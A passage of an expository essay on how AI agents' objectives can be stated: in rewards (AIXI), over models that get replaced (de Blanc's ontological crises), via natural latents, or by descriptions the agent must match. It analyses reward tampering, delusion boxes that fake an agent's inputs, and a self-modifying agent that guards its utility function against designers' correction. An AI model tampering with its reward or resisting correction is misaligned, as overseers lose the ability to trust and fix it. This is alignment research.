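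AIXI also starts with every computable hypothesis, so it would have given relativity some credence before anyone formulated it. Hutter claims that this starting point essentially solves or avoids the problem of old evidence. A real agent would have to start with a shorter list of hypotheses and might add to it later. But its objective would survive the addition, because the new hypothesis would also predict rewards.

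An objective stated in rewards always has something to apply to, because the agent receives some number as its reward in every cycle, whatever the world contains. A stipulated definition of "cat", by contrast, does not guarantee that any cats exist.

### The signal and what it measures

Designers may want an agent to keep cats safe, but an objective stated in rewards refers only to numbers. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an agent which learns its goal from observations can never separate the message from what it refers to. If people send a large reward to show that something in the world has satisfied them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

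*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, explains the argument for a general audience. In its example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. The agent sees the display through a camera and receives that number as its reward. All its past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so it has two hypotheses about what will determine its future rewards. It can test them by putting a piece of paper with a number on it between the camera and the box.

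Suppose the box has been showing about 0.6, and the agent writes a 1 on the paper. It will still get 0.6 if its rewards follow the box, but it will get 1 if they follow the camera. If it considers the two hypotheses equally likely, it expects 0.8 with the paper and 0.6 without it, so the experiment is worth the small effort. The agent then sees a 1 and receives a reward of 1, so it can discard the hypothesis about the box. No similar experiment could count against the hypothesis about the camera, because every reward the agent receives comes through the camera.

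The argument assumes that the agent loses little by running such tests and does not start out strongly convinced that rewards follow the box. Designers could try to build in that conviction, but they cannot do so in AIXI, because a program's length determines its initial weight, and "rewards follow the camera" is not obviously a longer program than "rewards follow the box". Even an agent with that conviction would need to represent the box separately from its image, which it cannot do in terms of percepts alone.

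### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked which kinds of agent would take control of their own inputs. According to LessWrong, an online forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau's thought experiment places a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. In each cycle the agent sends an action to the world and a short program to the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the program leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs whatever the agent likes.

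They compared four agents, all modelled on AIXI but with different utility functions:

| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Yes, to set its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching, as soon as possible, a goal defined by observations | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
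| Knowledge-seeking | Eliminating hypotheses about its environment | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent can prefer to use the box without being certain that it exists. Let p be its credence that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects if it has a box but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth more than p, since the agent gets the full reward of 1 if the box is there. Not using it is worth less than p × r + (1 − p), even if the agent gets the full reward whenever there is no box. Using the box is therefore the better choice whenever p is above 1 / (2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time its credence passes 2/3.

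The goal-seeking agent can be much less sure that faking its observations will work and still try it, because it values a goal half as much for each step of delay. If it needs ten steps to reach the goal honestly but only three to fake the necessary observations, it will try faking them when its credence that this will work is above 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128.

Hutter compared hacking a reward system to taking drugs, and thought AIXI would probably not do it because it would die and so collect little reward in the long run. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a human drug user, the reinforcement-learning agent can rewrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, so it can still see danger coming. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so using the box blinds them. When Ring and Orseau also let the environment alter the agent's code, they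 found that under certain simplifying conditions the best strategy for the reinforcement-learning agent was the same as for an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged.

Stating an objective in percepts doesn't always lead an agent to fake them. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility function is also defined on its history of actions and percepts, but the agent would learn nothing about the world behind the box from observations it had programmed itself. An agent that seeks only knowledge has no particular reason to keep cats safe, though, and might learn more by dissecting one. Ring and Orseau also describe most of their results as statements supported by arguments, not as theorems, and their argument about this agent concerns a version that already knows its environment.

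### Judging the future by present or future utility

The delusion box changes what reaches the utility function, but an agent that can edit its own code could change the function itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for legal moves and wins. The agent discovers a bug that lets it set its utility function to 1 in all circumstances by typing a command. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates possible futures.

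Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a steady utility of 1 per step adds up to 10. The agent averages a utility of 0.5 per step if it keeps playing properly. After the change, it would have no reason to play well and would average 0.1 by its original standard.

| Agent | How it judges the future | Keeps its utility function | Sets utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
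| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that it will go on choosing as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present function, allowing for the change in its choices | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent sees no difference and might type it by accident. The realistic agent refuses, because its future self would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal strategy will adopt only strategies that are equally good by its original utility function. The proof assumes the agent knows the effects of its self-modifications.

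So an agent can protect its utility function from itself as well as from evidence. It will then also protect a mistaken function and resist designers who try to correct it. If the designers had planned for the function to change as the agent learned more about their wishes, the agent would prefer to stop learning.

The theorem also does not reduce the agent's incentive to use a delusion box. If the realistic chess agent's utility is the latest reward, it will not edit its utility function, but it may edit the chess program to report a win after every move, because its current utility function rates that future highly.

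### Percepts in a physical machine

AIXI computes its actions outside the environment and receives its percepts directly, but a physical agent's reward passes through several devices before reaching it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two places where an agent might interfere with this process. In its running example, an agent earns reward for each diamond in a goal area and loses reward for each rock. The agent could rewrite the program that calculates the reward so that rocks count as diamonds, or it could give the program false information about what is in the goal area.

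In either case, the reward that the agent observes differs from the one its designers intended. But it is unclear which physical event counts as observing a reward. In the example of the magic box, the number appears on the display, in the camera, in a cable and finally in the computer's memory. Covering the display with paper showed that the reward depends on the number in the camera rather than the one on the display. An agent that interfered with the cable could show in the same way that the reward depends on the number in the cable, and it could then repeat the test with the memory. If a technician copied the agent to a second computer, each computer would have its own memory and its own rewards, and the formula doesn't determine which of them the original agent should care about. An agent that includes itself in its picture of the world has to identify "my future rewards" with something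 in that picture, and it may discover that nothing fits that description, or that two things do.

Designers can also replace sensors, for example by swapping the agent's camera for one that detects heat. An agent that maximizes a separate reward signal learns this like any other fact, by keeping the programs whose output changes on the day of the swap. But if the designers had defined the objective by the images themselves, assigning high utility to images that look like cats, the agent would score nothing after the swap, however safe the cats were, because the new camera produces no such images. The agent would still have the same utility function, but the symbols it evaluates would have different causes.

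If the new camera sends symbols that the old one never used, the objective may become undefined. AIXI's guarantee holds only for a fixed set of percepts. Someone would have to decide how to translate the new symbols into the old ones, and could get it wrong.

Percepts, like C. I. Lewis's certainties, seem secure from revision because they include no claim about their causes. AIXI also remembers all its percepts perfectly, which a physical agent does not. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) adds that AIXI assumes classical physics and objective histories, under which there is always a fact about which percepts have occurred.

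### Wider utility functions and histories that break off

Rewards are only one way to assign utilities to percepts. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to utility functions defined on whole histories of actions and percepts, with or without rewards. The utility function must be continuous, meaning that the longer a history gets, the less the rest of it can change the utility. Without this condition there may be no best plan, as in the earlier example where pressing the button a day later was always slightly better.

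Because histories include the agent's actions, designers could give a low utility to histories in which the agent tampers with its inputs. But they would have to know in advance which actions count as tampering, and the same robot arm movement might repair a camera in one environment and cover it in another.

A more promising utility function would assign each history the credence that the cats are safe, given everything the agent has done and seen. Faking the camera images would not raise this credence, because the history would include the faking, and faked images are no evidence about the cats. But to calculate the credence, the agent needs hypotheses in which something represents the cats, and AIXI's programs don't label what their parts represent. Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends model-based utility functions, which apply to features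 of the environment that the agent infers from its percepts. These functions therefore give up the safety of being defined only in terms of percepts.

Wyeth and Hutter mainly address a gap in AIXI's predictions. Some programs output a few percepts and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so AIXI has to keep them among its hypotheses. As a result, its credences in the possible next percepts can sum to less than 1, for example to 0.9. One can read the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies and receives no more percepts, or as ignorance about what comes next. On the second reading, one can value each action by the worst way of filling the gap.

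Their example is an environment with two actions. Action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the history breaks off first. The first reward counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, the third for 1/8, and so on. An agent that always takes action 1 gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The value of always taking action 2 depends on how one treats the missing probability:

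| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ignorance, worst case, if rewards can be 0, 1 or 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ignorance, worst case, if rewards can only be 1 or 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled, as if the history could not break off | 1 | 2 |

The first two treatments agree because the worst that can happen to a living agent is then a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as death. In the third row, even the worst continuation brings a reward of 1 in every cycle, so action 2 becomes the better choice. The environment and the rewards the agent actually receives are the same in every row.

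Under the death reading, the agent's choices also depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Suppose the designers subtract 3 from every reward, so that action 1 brings −2 each time and action 2 brings −1. This would not change the choices of an agent that could not die. But if death still counts as 0, always taking action 1 is now worth −2 and always taking action 2 about −0.33, so the agent switches to the action that may kill it. Wyeth and Hutter note that *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already studied suicidal behaviour in agents whose rewards are negative.

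Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. The worst-case method has a mathematical advantage: under certain conditions, a computer can approach the resulting values from below with ever better estimates. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and they leave open whether some form of rescaling would be better. The agent can't settle the matter from its percepts, because a history that has broken off contains no later percept to learn from, so the designers have to choose a treatment when they write the utility function.

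## Objectives stated in a model that is later replaced

Designers who care about cats rather than signals can define the objective over the agent's ontology, the set of states and entities in its model of the world. If the designers built the model themselves, they know which states contain safe cats and can give each state a value. But a capable agent will eventually find a better model, and the values are defined only for the states of the old one.

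When an agent replaces the model in which its objective is stated, it can face what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that uses classical physics is meant to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its utility function hasn't changed, but the function assigns no value to any state in the new model, so the agent can't plan until someone translates the function into the new model's terms. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the loss of religious faith as a human example. A believer may come to see their goals as obsolete or even meaningless, and has to rebuild them.

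Here the agent gives up its whole list of possibilities, whereas the discovery of hybrid creatures only added one to the list and left the old values unchanged. An objective stated in rewards, like AIXI's, would avoid the crisis, but de Blanc wants the utility function to describe the changes in the world that designers care about.

### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc uses simple models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and that state produces a sensor reading with some probability. Two kinds of matrix describe such a model completely. For each action x, a matrix T^x gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A single matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has the matrices T0^x and A0, and the new one has T1^x and A1. Both models have the same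 possible actions and sensor readings.

The translation is a map φ that assigns to each new state s a set of probabilities over the old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o), summed over the old states o.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should match them almost exactly. To find such a map, he adds a second map ψ from old states to new ones (he writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse) and chooses the pair that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a new state into old states with φ, predicting the effect of an action with the old model, and translating the result back with ψ should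 give an answer close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and a state and its translation should produce similar sensor readings.

He measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p ‖ q) = Σ p × log(p / q), which is 0 if the distributions p and q are the same and grows as q becomes a worse approximation to p. Adding up the divergences for every state gives the quantity to minimize:

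Σ [D(T1^x ‖ ψ T0^x φ) + D(T0^x ‖ φ T1^x ψ)] + D(A1 ‖ A0 φ) + D(A0 ‖ A1 ψ), where the sum runs over the actions x.

(The formula as de Blanc prints it has an extra map in each of the last two terms, but his text describes the version given here, and the matrices only fit together this way.)

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. His program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. It found several maps that no small change could improve, and he reports the best from ten runs. The table gives that map, the resulting values for the agent's goal, and the values the map would give for two other goals.

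| New cell | Old cell | Goal: right end | Goal: second cell from the left | Goal: as far right as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, which is the answer most people would give. The other columns are less clear-cut. An agent that wanted to be in the second cell now gets half the value from being in the third. In the last column, each step to the right used to add 1, but the two middle steps of the new corridor add only 0.5 each, so the average preserves the order of the values but not their equal spacing.

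*Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that descriptions of ontological crises usually use examples where it is moderately obvious how people would want to resolve them. The resolution is moderately obvious for the right end of a corridor, but not for machines that purr.

### How evidence enters the translation

Suppose the cat-protecting agent's old ontology contains only cats, which always purr and are worth 10, and appliances, which always hum and are worth 0. The new ontology contains animals, which always purr, appliances, which always hum, and cat-shaped machines, which sometimes purr and sometimes hum. For simplicity, suppose the agent's only action is to wait, and waiting never turns one kind of thing into another. Minimizing de Blanc's quantity translates animals as cats and appliances as appliances. A machine's value depends on how often it purrs.

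| How often machines purr | Weight on "cat" in the best translation | Value of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 10 |
| 70% of the time | 0.88 | 8.8 |
| 50% of the time | 0.79 or 0.21 | 7.9 or 2.1 |
| 30% of the time | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

The agent learns how often machines purr by listening to them, so the evidence determines a machine's value, though nobody asked the designers whether purring was what they cared about. When the estimate is 50%, two translations are equally good, and the agent's choice depends on which one its search happens to reach. A compromise with equal weights scores worse, because the method loses less information by matching the machines mainly to one old category than by splitting them between two. As a result, small changes in the estimate near 50% can change the value sharply. If further listening lowers the estimate from 51% to 49%, a machine's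 value under the best translation drops from about 8 to about 2.

One can still say that the objective hasn't changed if "objective" means the old values together with the rule for translating them, since the designers fixed both in advance. But these don't determine what the agent will protect until evidence fills in the new model. To settle more in advance, De Blanc suggests that a programmer could specify a family of ontologies and have the utility function translated into all of them before turning the agent on. The agent would then use evidence only to learn which ontology is right and which state it is in, much as an agent with utilities for complete worlds uses evidence to learn which world is actual. In the example, each row of the table would belong to a different ontology and keep its value forever. This protects the values in every ontology the family includes, but an agent that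 arrives at a theory outside the family still needs a new translation.

Often the agent would not need to search for a map between the old model and the new one, because the evidence for a new theory also indicates how it relates to the old one. Physicists who explained heat by the motion of molecules identified temperature with average molecular energy as part of the explanation, rather than by matching two separate models afterwards. A translation reached this way is less arbitrary, but it is also a scientific claim that later evidence could overturn.

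### Old states with no counterpart, or with several

The probabilities in φ must sum to 1 for every new state, so each new state gets the value of one old state or a mixture of several. The method can't leave a new state unmatched, even if it resembles nothing the agent used to value or disvalue. Applied to the believer's goal of pleasing God, it would give the old value to conditions in the godless world that produce the experiences the believer expected when God was pleased, such as peace of mind after prayer. Some people who lose their faith still value that peace, but others conclude that the goal was a mistake. The agent could treat a large minimum divergence as a sign that the two ontologies match badly, but its designers would have to decide how large is too large.

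The opposite problem can arise even without a new theory. Suppose the old model had two states for a resting cat, "content", worth 10, and "in hidden pain", worth 2. Both produce the same sensor readings, and each persists whatever the agent does. A map that swaps these states scores as well as one that keeps them in place, even if the "new" ontology is an exact copy of the old. The states differ only in their labels, which the method must ignore under de Blanc's first requirement. A designer could add a rule to prefer the labels the agent already uses, but that would help only as long as later models keep those labels.

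jimrandomh (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, opened a discussion of the paper on LessWrong. One commenter considered the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc himself calls his method ad hoc and says that he wanted to open the subject rather than close it. The tie between the two cat states supports the commenter, since no improvement in the algorithm can break it without some further view about what the values were for.

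Another commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetrical, and worried about how an agent using it would behave as it changed ontologies. De Blanc adds the divergences in both directions, so the total stays the same when the two ontologies are exchanged, which partly answers the worry about symmetry. Another problem is that D(p ‖ q) is infinite if q gives probability 0 to an outcome that has positive probability under p. If a state in the new model can produce a sensor reading that no state in the old model could, every map has an infinite score, and none is best. Such discoveries are among the most likely reasons for giving up a model. The designers can avoid the infinity by allowing a small chance of error in every reading, but the chance they choose will affect the translation.

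Repeated translation can also erode an objective. De Blanc observes that going from one corridor to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is roughly true when starting from the old corridor, but an agent that starts in the middle cell of the new one returns to it with a probability of only 0.28. If an agent that values only the second cell adopts the five-cell model, later returns to the four-cell model, and translates its current values each time, it ends up valuing the second cell at 0.85 and the third at 0.14. It can avoid this by storing its original utility function and always translating from that, but it must then keep the original ontology as well.

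### Keeping the old ontology for evaluation only

A simpler proposal is to let the agent use whatever model predicts best, but require it to always evaluate outcomes in its original ontology. An agent that came to see people as arrangements of cells would still care about people, because its values are defined in the original ontology, which includes the term "person" but not "arrangement of cells".

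To choose an action, however, the agent has to combine the two ontologies. The new model gives it probabilities for new states, and the utility function accepts only old ones:

The expected utility of an action a is EU(a) = Σ P_new(s | a) × [Σ φ(o | s) × U(o)], where the outer sum is over new states s and the inner sum is over old states o.

The proposal tells the agent where its values are but doesn't supply φ. One could bar the agent from using a translation until the translation gives the same answers as the old ontology on every question of value. That test covers only questions the old ontology can answer, so it can confirm that animals are still worth 10 but can't check a value for machines if the old ontology had none.

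In a cleverer version, the agent uses the new model to predict sensor readings but still uses the old model to interpret them. In the five-cell corridor, an agent that starts at the left end and takes three steps to the right will see that it is at neither end. According to the old model it must be at the right end, so the reading has probability 0 and the old model cannot interpret it. If the designers had allowed for steps that occasionally fail, the agent would infer from the old model that one had failed. After a fourth step, it would correctly infer that it was at the right end.

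The same tolerance produces strange results for the machines. Suppose the old model says that 1% of a cat's sounds are hums and 1% of an appliance's sounds are purrs. A purr then multiplies the odds of "cat" to "appliance" by 99, and a hum divides them by 99. If the odds start even, six purrs and four hums from a machine make them 9,801 to 1 in favour of a cat, while four purrs and six hums make them 9,801 to 1 in favour of an appliance. A machine that purrs half the time would therefore be worth almost 10 on some days and almost 0 on others, though the new model classifies it as the same machine every day. The old model gives such extreme odds because it doesn't include anything that purrs half the time.

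The agent could also refuse to adopt a new ontology. If its prior covers enough possibilities, it can explain any observation in its original terms, so its utility function always applies. The agent in the corridor would go on believing in four cells and an unreliable motor. If its prior is too narrow, its predictions will get worse as evidence comes in. Even when it predicts well, it may rely on elaborate hypotheses in which the old terms no longer refer to what the designers had in mind. Evidence then cannot revise the objective, but what satisfies it may have little to do with cats.

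### Variables that survive any new model

All these proposals start with an old model and a new one, then look for a translation between them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, instead ask which parts of a model are sure to have counterparts in models the agent hasn't yet seen. They begin from a problem they trace to Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions but have entirely different internal structures. In practice, they note, different minds often seem to arrive at similar concepts. For example, babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and engineers can merge separately trained neural networks. Their theorem gives conditions under which two models are guaranteed to share concepts in this way.

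The theorem is about latent variables, which are quantities in a model that the agent infers but doesn't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin. These matter for objectives because, as *Why Care About Natural Latents?* puts it, the inputs to people's values are latent variables in their models of the world, not low-level states of the universe. Suppose Alice has a model with a latent variable Λ, Bob has a model with a latent variable Γ, and there are two things both can observe, X1 and X2. The theorem uses three conditions:

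- Agreement: the two models give the same probability to every combination of X1 and X2.
- Mediation: once the latent variable is known, X1 and X2 are independent, so P(X1 and X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ). The same holds for Γ in Bob's model.
- Redundancy: X1 alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X2 alone.

A variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. If Alice's Λ is one, then Bob's Γ determines it, whatever else his model contains. Suppose instead that, given some value of Γ, Λ had one value with probability 0.70 and another with probability 0.30. The two observations are independent given Γ, so X1 and X2 would indicate different values of Λ with probability 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.42. Redundancy requires them always to indicate the same value, so no value of Γ can leave Λ uncertain.

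Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If Λ satisfies mediation and Alice wants a guarantee that covers every model Bob might have, Λ must be a natural latent. Bob may use X1 as his latent variable, since X1 and X2 are independent once X1 is known. Alice's guarantee then requires that X1 determine Λ. Bob could also use X2, so X2 must determine Λ too, and these two requirements together are redundancy. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* explains that a variable satisfying mediation contains essentially all the information the observations share, so it must include everything in a variable satisfying redundancy, which contains only shared information.

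Temperature is a standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring any one sizeable portion is enough to estimate the temperature precisely. Given the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated portions are approximately independent. So adopting quantum physics is less of a threat to the objective of de Blanc's agent than it seemed. If the quantum model predicts the same behaviour for two separate portions of the gas and fully explains why they are correlated, the agent can compute the temperature from it, even if the model doesn't include atoms.

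Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. In their worked example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000. Unless the coin is almost fair, the answer is the same for both batches. Knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other's answer. The two batches are independent once the bias is known, so by the theorem, knowing the bias must leave an average uncertainty about the answer of at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

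### Objectives without a guarantee

The agreement condition is a problem for an agent in a crisis, because such an agent has usually found that its old model predicts badly. The theorem can still help if the old model was right about some pair of observations, even if the two models disagree about everything else. But it doesn't protect an objective defined by the part of the model that failed. For example, the four-cell and five-cell corridor models predict different observations after three steps, so the theorem doesn't apply to those observations.

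The designers' choice of observations also matters. Suppose X1 is how a creature looks and behaves in the kitchen, and X2 is how it looks and behaves in the garden. Either is enough to tell cat-like creatures from dog-like ones, and the two are otherwise unrelated. Suppose also that the old model, which describes the creatures as animals, and the new model, which describes them as machines, make the same predictions about both places. The kind of creature is then a natural latent, and the agent can recover it from the new model and carry on guarding the machines. Whether the creature is made of flesh doesn't affect either observation, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent can recover this distinction. The designers could make it observable by adding a metal detector in both places. But if the old model was certain that every detector would stay silent, the two models disagree about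 the observations and the theorem no longer applies.

So an objective has no guaranteed counterpart in the new model if it depends on something hidden, like the cat's unexpressed pain, or on a variable that the observations reveal only imperfectly. For example, psychologists use factor analysis to explain people's scores on many tests by a few hidden factors, such as general ability, which no single score reveals exactly. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, stresses that the factors remain inherently indeterminate even if the analyst knows how many there are and has chosen how to rotate them. Two analysts could therefore agree about every test score and still disagree about whose ability was higher.

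Wentworth and Lorell hoped to extend the guarantee to some of these cases. They call a latent variable "stochastic" if it satisfies mediation and if, once we know either observation, the other adds no information about it, even though neither is enough to determine it exactly. One reader of their 2025 post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, gave the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples, neither of which is enough to determine the exact temperature. The post argued that in such cases there is always some coarser variable that can be determined from either observation alone. Here that would be roughly whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs, provided goose pimples appear or disappear at the same point. An agent whose objective was to keep the room at exactly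 21 degrees could rely on finding only this two-way division in a new model.

The proof contained an invalid step. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, August 2026) gives a new, computer-checked proof that the total error for the coarser variable is at most 1,771 times the total error for the original. Under that bound, a total error of 0.01 bits could grow to almost 18 bits, which guarantees practically nothing about a yes-or-no variable. A contributor to the discussion soon reported a proof with a factor of 96, which still allows almost a full bit of error. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2. A factor that small would make the extension useful for objectives, but nobody has proved it yet.

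An agent's own actions can also violate the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes fixed probabilities for X1 and X2, but an agent that pursues an objective tries to change them. If an agent whose task is to keep a room warm heats only the air around the thermometer, that air and the air by the window no longer have the same temperature. The room's temperature was sure to survive a change of model, but it is no longer a single variable because the agent optimized it.

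Even where the guarantee holds, it establishes only that some function of the new model's variables gives the old variable. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate must still find out which words refer to which natural latents, and that this is hard. An agent with a new model and an old instruction to protect cats must likewise find out which function of its new variables corresponds to "cats".

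## Objectives given by a description the agent must apply

Designers cannot write that function in advance, because they have not seen the model it will apply to. Instead, they can give the agent a description and have it search its current model for whatever fits. De Blanc's maps convert values for an old model into values for a new one, but the agent can apply a description to the new model directly. The description's wording never changes, and evidence determines only what fits it.

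### A variable the agent never sees

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) works through a small example of this approach. How much of the utility function designers can write in advance depends on what they know about the environment. They can define utility directly over the model if they know the environment completely, as in chess, but can't define it over a model at all if they know nothing. The physical world falls in between. Designers know that it contains people, and roughly what people look and sound like, but not what model the agent will learn. So they put specifications such as a name, a picture or a recording in the utility function, and the agent matches these to structures in its learned model.

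The environment in the example has three variables, s, r and v, each of which is on or off. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is on if exactly one of r and v was on at the previous step, but this result is reversed with probability 0.01. The agent sees s and v but never r. It also has a delusion box, which lets it replace what it sees with values it chooses. Without reversals, the variables repeat a seven-step cycle. If all three are off, they stay off until a reversal starts the cycle.

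| Step | s (seen) | v (seen) | r (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | off |
| 2 | off | off | on |
| 3 | on | on | off |
| 4 | on | off | on |
| 5 | on | on | on |
| 6 | off | on | on |
| 7 | off | on | off |

The agent doesn't know in advance how many variables there are. At each step it sets a switch, and it gets a utility of 1 if the switch matches "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 if it doesn't.

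During a training period, the agent only tries to learn a model. The two variables it sees can't explain the sequence alone. They have the same values at steps 1 and 4, but both are off after step 1 and both are on after step 4, so something unseen must differ between those steps. When the agent overwrites its observations for a while and then looks again, the cycle has usually continued as it would have without the interference, so the environment must store the current position in the cycle. Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably settle on the right model, in which exactly one variable is unobserved. The description then matches that variable, and the agent can start guessing its value.

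Since r copies the previous value of s, an agent that looked at the last step knows r. If it stops looking, the occasional reversals make its guesses less reliable. It will be right about 95% of the time after ten steps and 66% after a hundred, and eventually it will do no better than chance. Using the delusion box would therefore lower its utility, so the agent doesn't use the box. The incentive to keep looking depends on the reversals, because an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable environment would not need to keep looking. Hibbard gives examples but does not prove in general that such agents never deceive themselves.

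The description works because it fits exactly one variable. Hibbard admits that it might fit none, or several. If the agent could also see r, there would be no unobserved variable to match. If the environment had a second hidden variable, the description would fit both and would not determine which one the agent should guess. Hibbard therefore treats the specification as an assumption that designers make in advance about the environment. He expects designers of complex agents to know enough to make sound assumptions and write flexible specifications. In a more realistic case, an agent might get a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, so it would have to recognize both John Smith and health. If the agent can't find a match, it may fail, or keep learning in the hope of finding one. As it learns, the same words may come to match something else.

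### An agent told to make diamond

Hibbard's description suits a model made of a few separate variables. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the harder problem of how to specify an agent that would turn as much matter as possible into diamond, given an enormous amount of computing power. He chose diamond because it seems to have an exact definition. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, the online reference work that Yudkowsky started, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

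The designers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of. Carbon atoms contain protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks may contain something nobody has discovered. Even if the designers do know, they may not know how to find diamond in the agent's model. AIXI illustrates this second problem, because its programs contain no labels for what their parts represent.

If the designers allow only hypotheses in which the universe consists of indivisible atoms, each labelled with its element, they can write a program that counts the diamond in any universe the agent considers. But real atoms have parts and obey quantum mechanics, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes our universe directly. Arbital predicts that the simplest hypothesis to fit the evidence will describe a huge computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows.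 The agent will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer, and it isn't clear what it would do in ours.

An agent that believed in quarks but assigned the same utility to every universe made of them would behave the same way. It would act as if it cared only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon, though its designers would think they had made a mistake about physics.

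Alternatively, the designers could describe carbon's structure, telling the agent to look for things made of six parts of one kind, six of another and six of a third, each bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The agent could repeat the search whenever its model changed. However, the designers would need to know both what carbon is like and how future models might represent it. They would also have to decide which unusual cases count. The search would miss carbon-14 because it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, though it forms the same chemical bonds. Nuclear physics doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 should count. Arbital compares this question to whether a chimpanzee is a person. People may agree on every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees.

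Another option is to show the agent pictures of diamonds and define diamond as whatever causes them. The agent's model must then represent causes, which AIXI's programs are not required to do. The agent also needs a way to pick out the diamond from the picture's other causes, such as the camera and the lamp. Arbital also describes how an advanced agent might conclude that its images probably come from a distant superintelligence that is simulating agents like it. The superintelligence could then control what the agent identified as the cause of its pictures.

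The agent could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but it would need to know what a programmer is. If its designers defined programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it might find only quantum fields and conclude there was nobody to ask. A commenter on the Arbital page replied that this happens only if designers define "programmer" by the parts of one particular model. An agent that learned from its percepts what a programmer was could learn it the same way under a new physical theory. This is a good reply about discoveries in physics, because programmers look and talk the same whatever they are made of. It helps less when the doubtful case involves something percepts don't reveal, such as whether a creature feels pain.

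### When something valuable turns out to be made of parts

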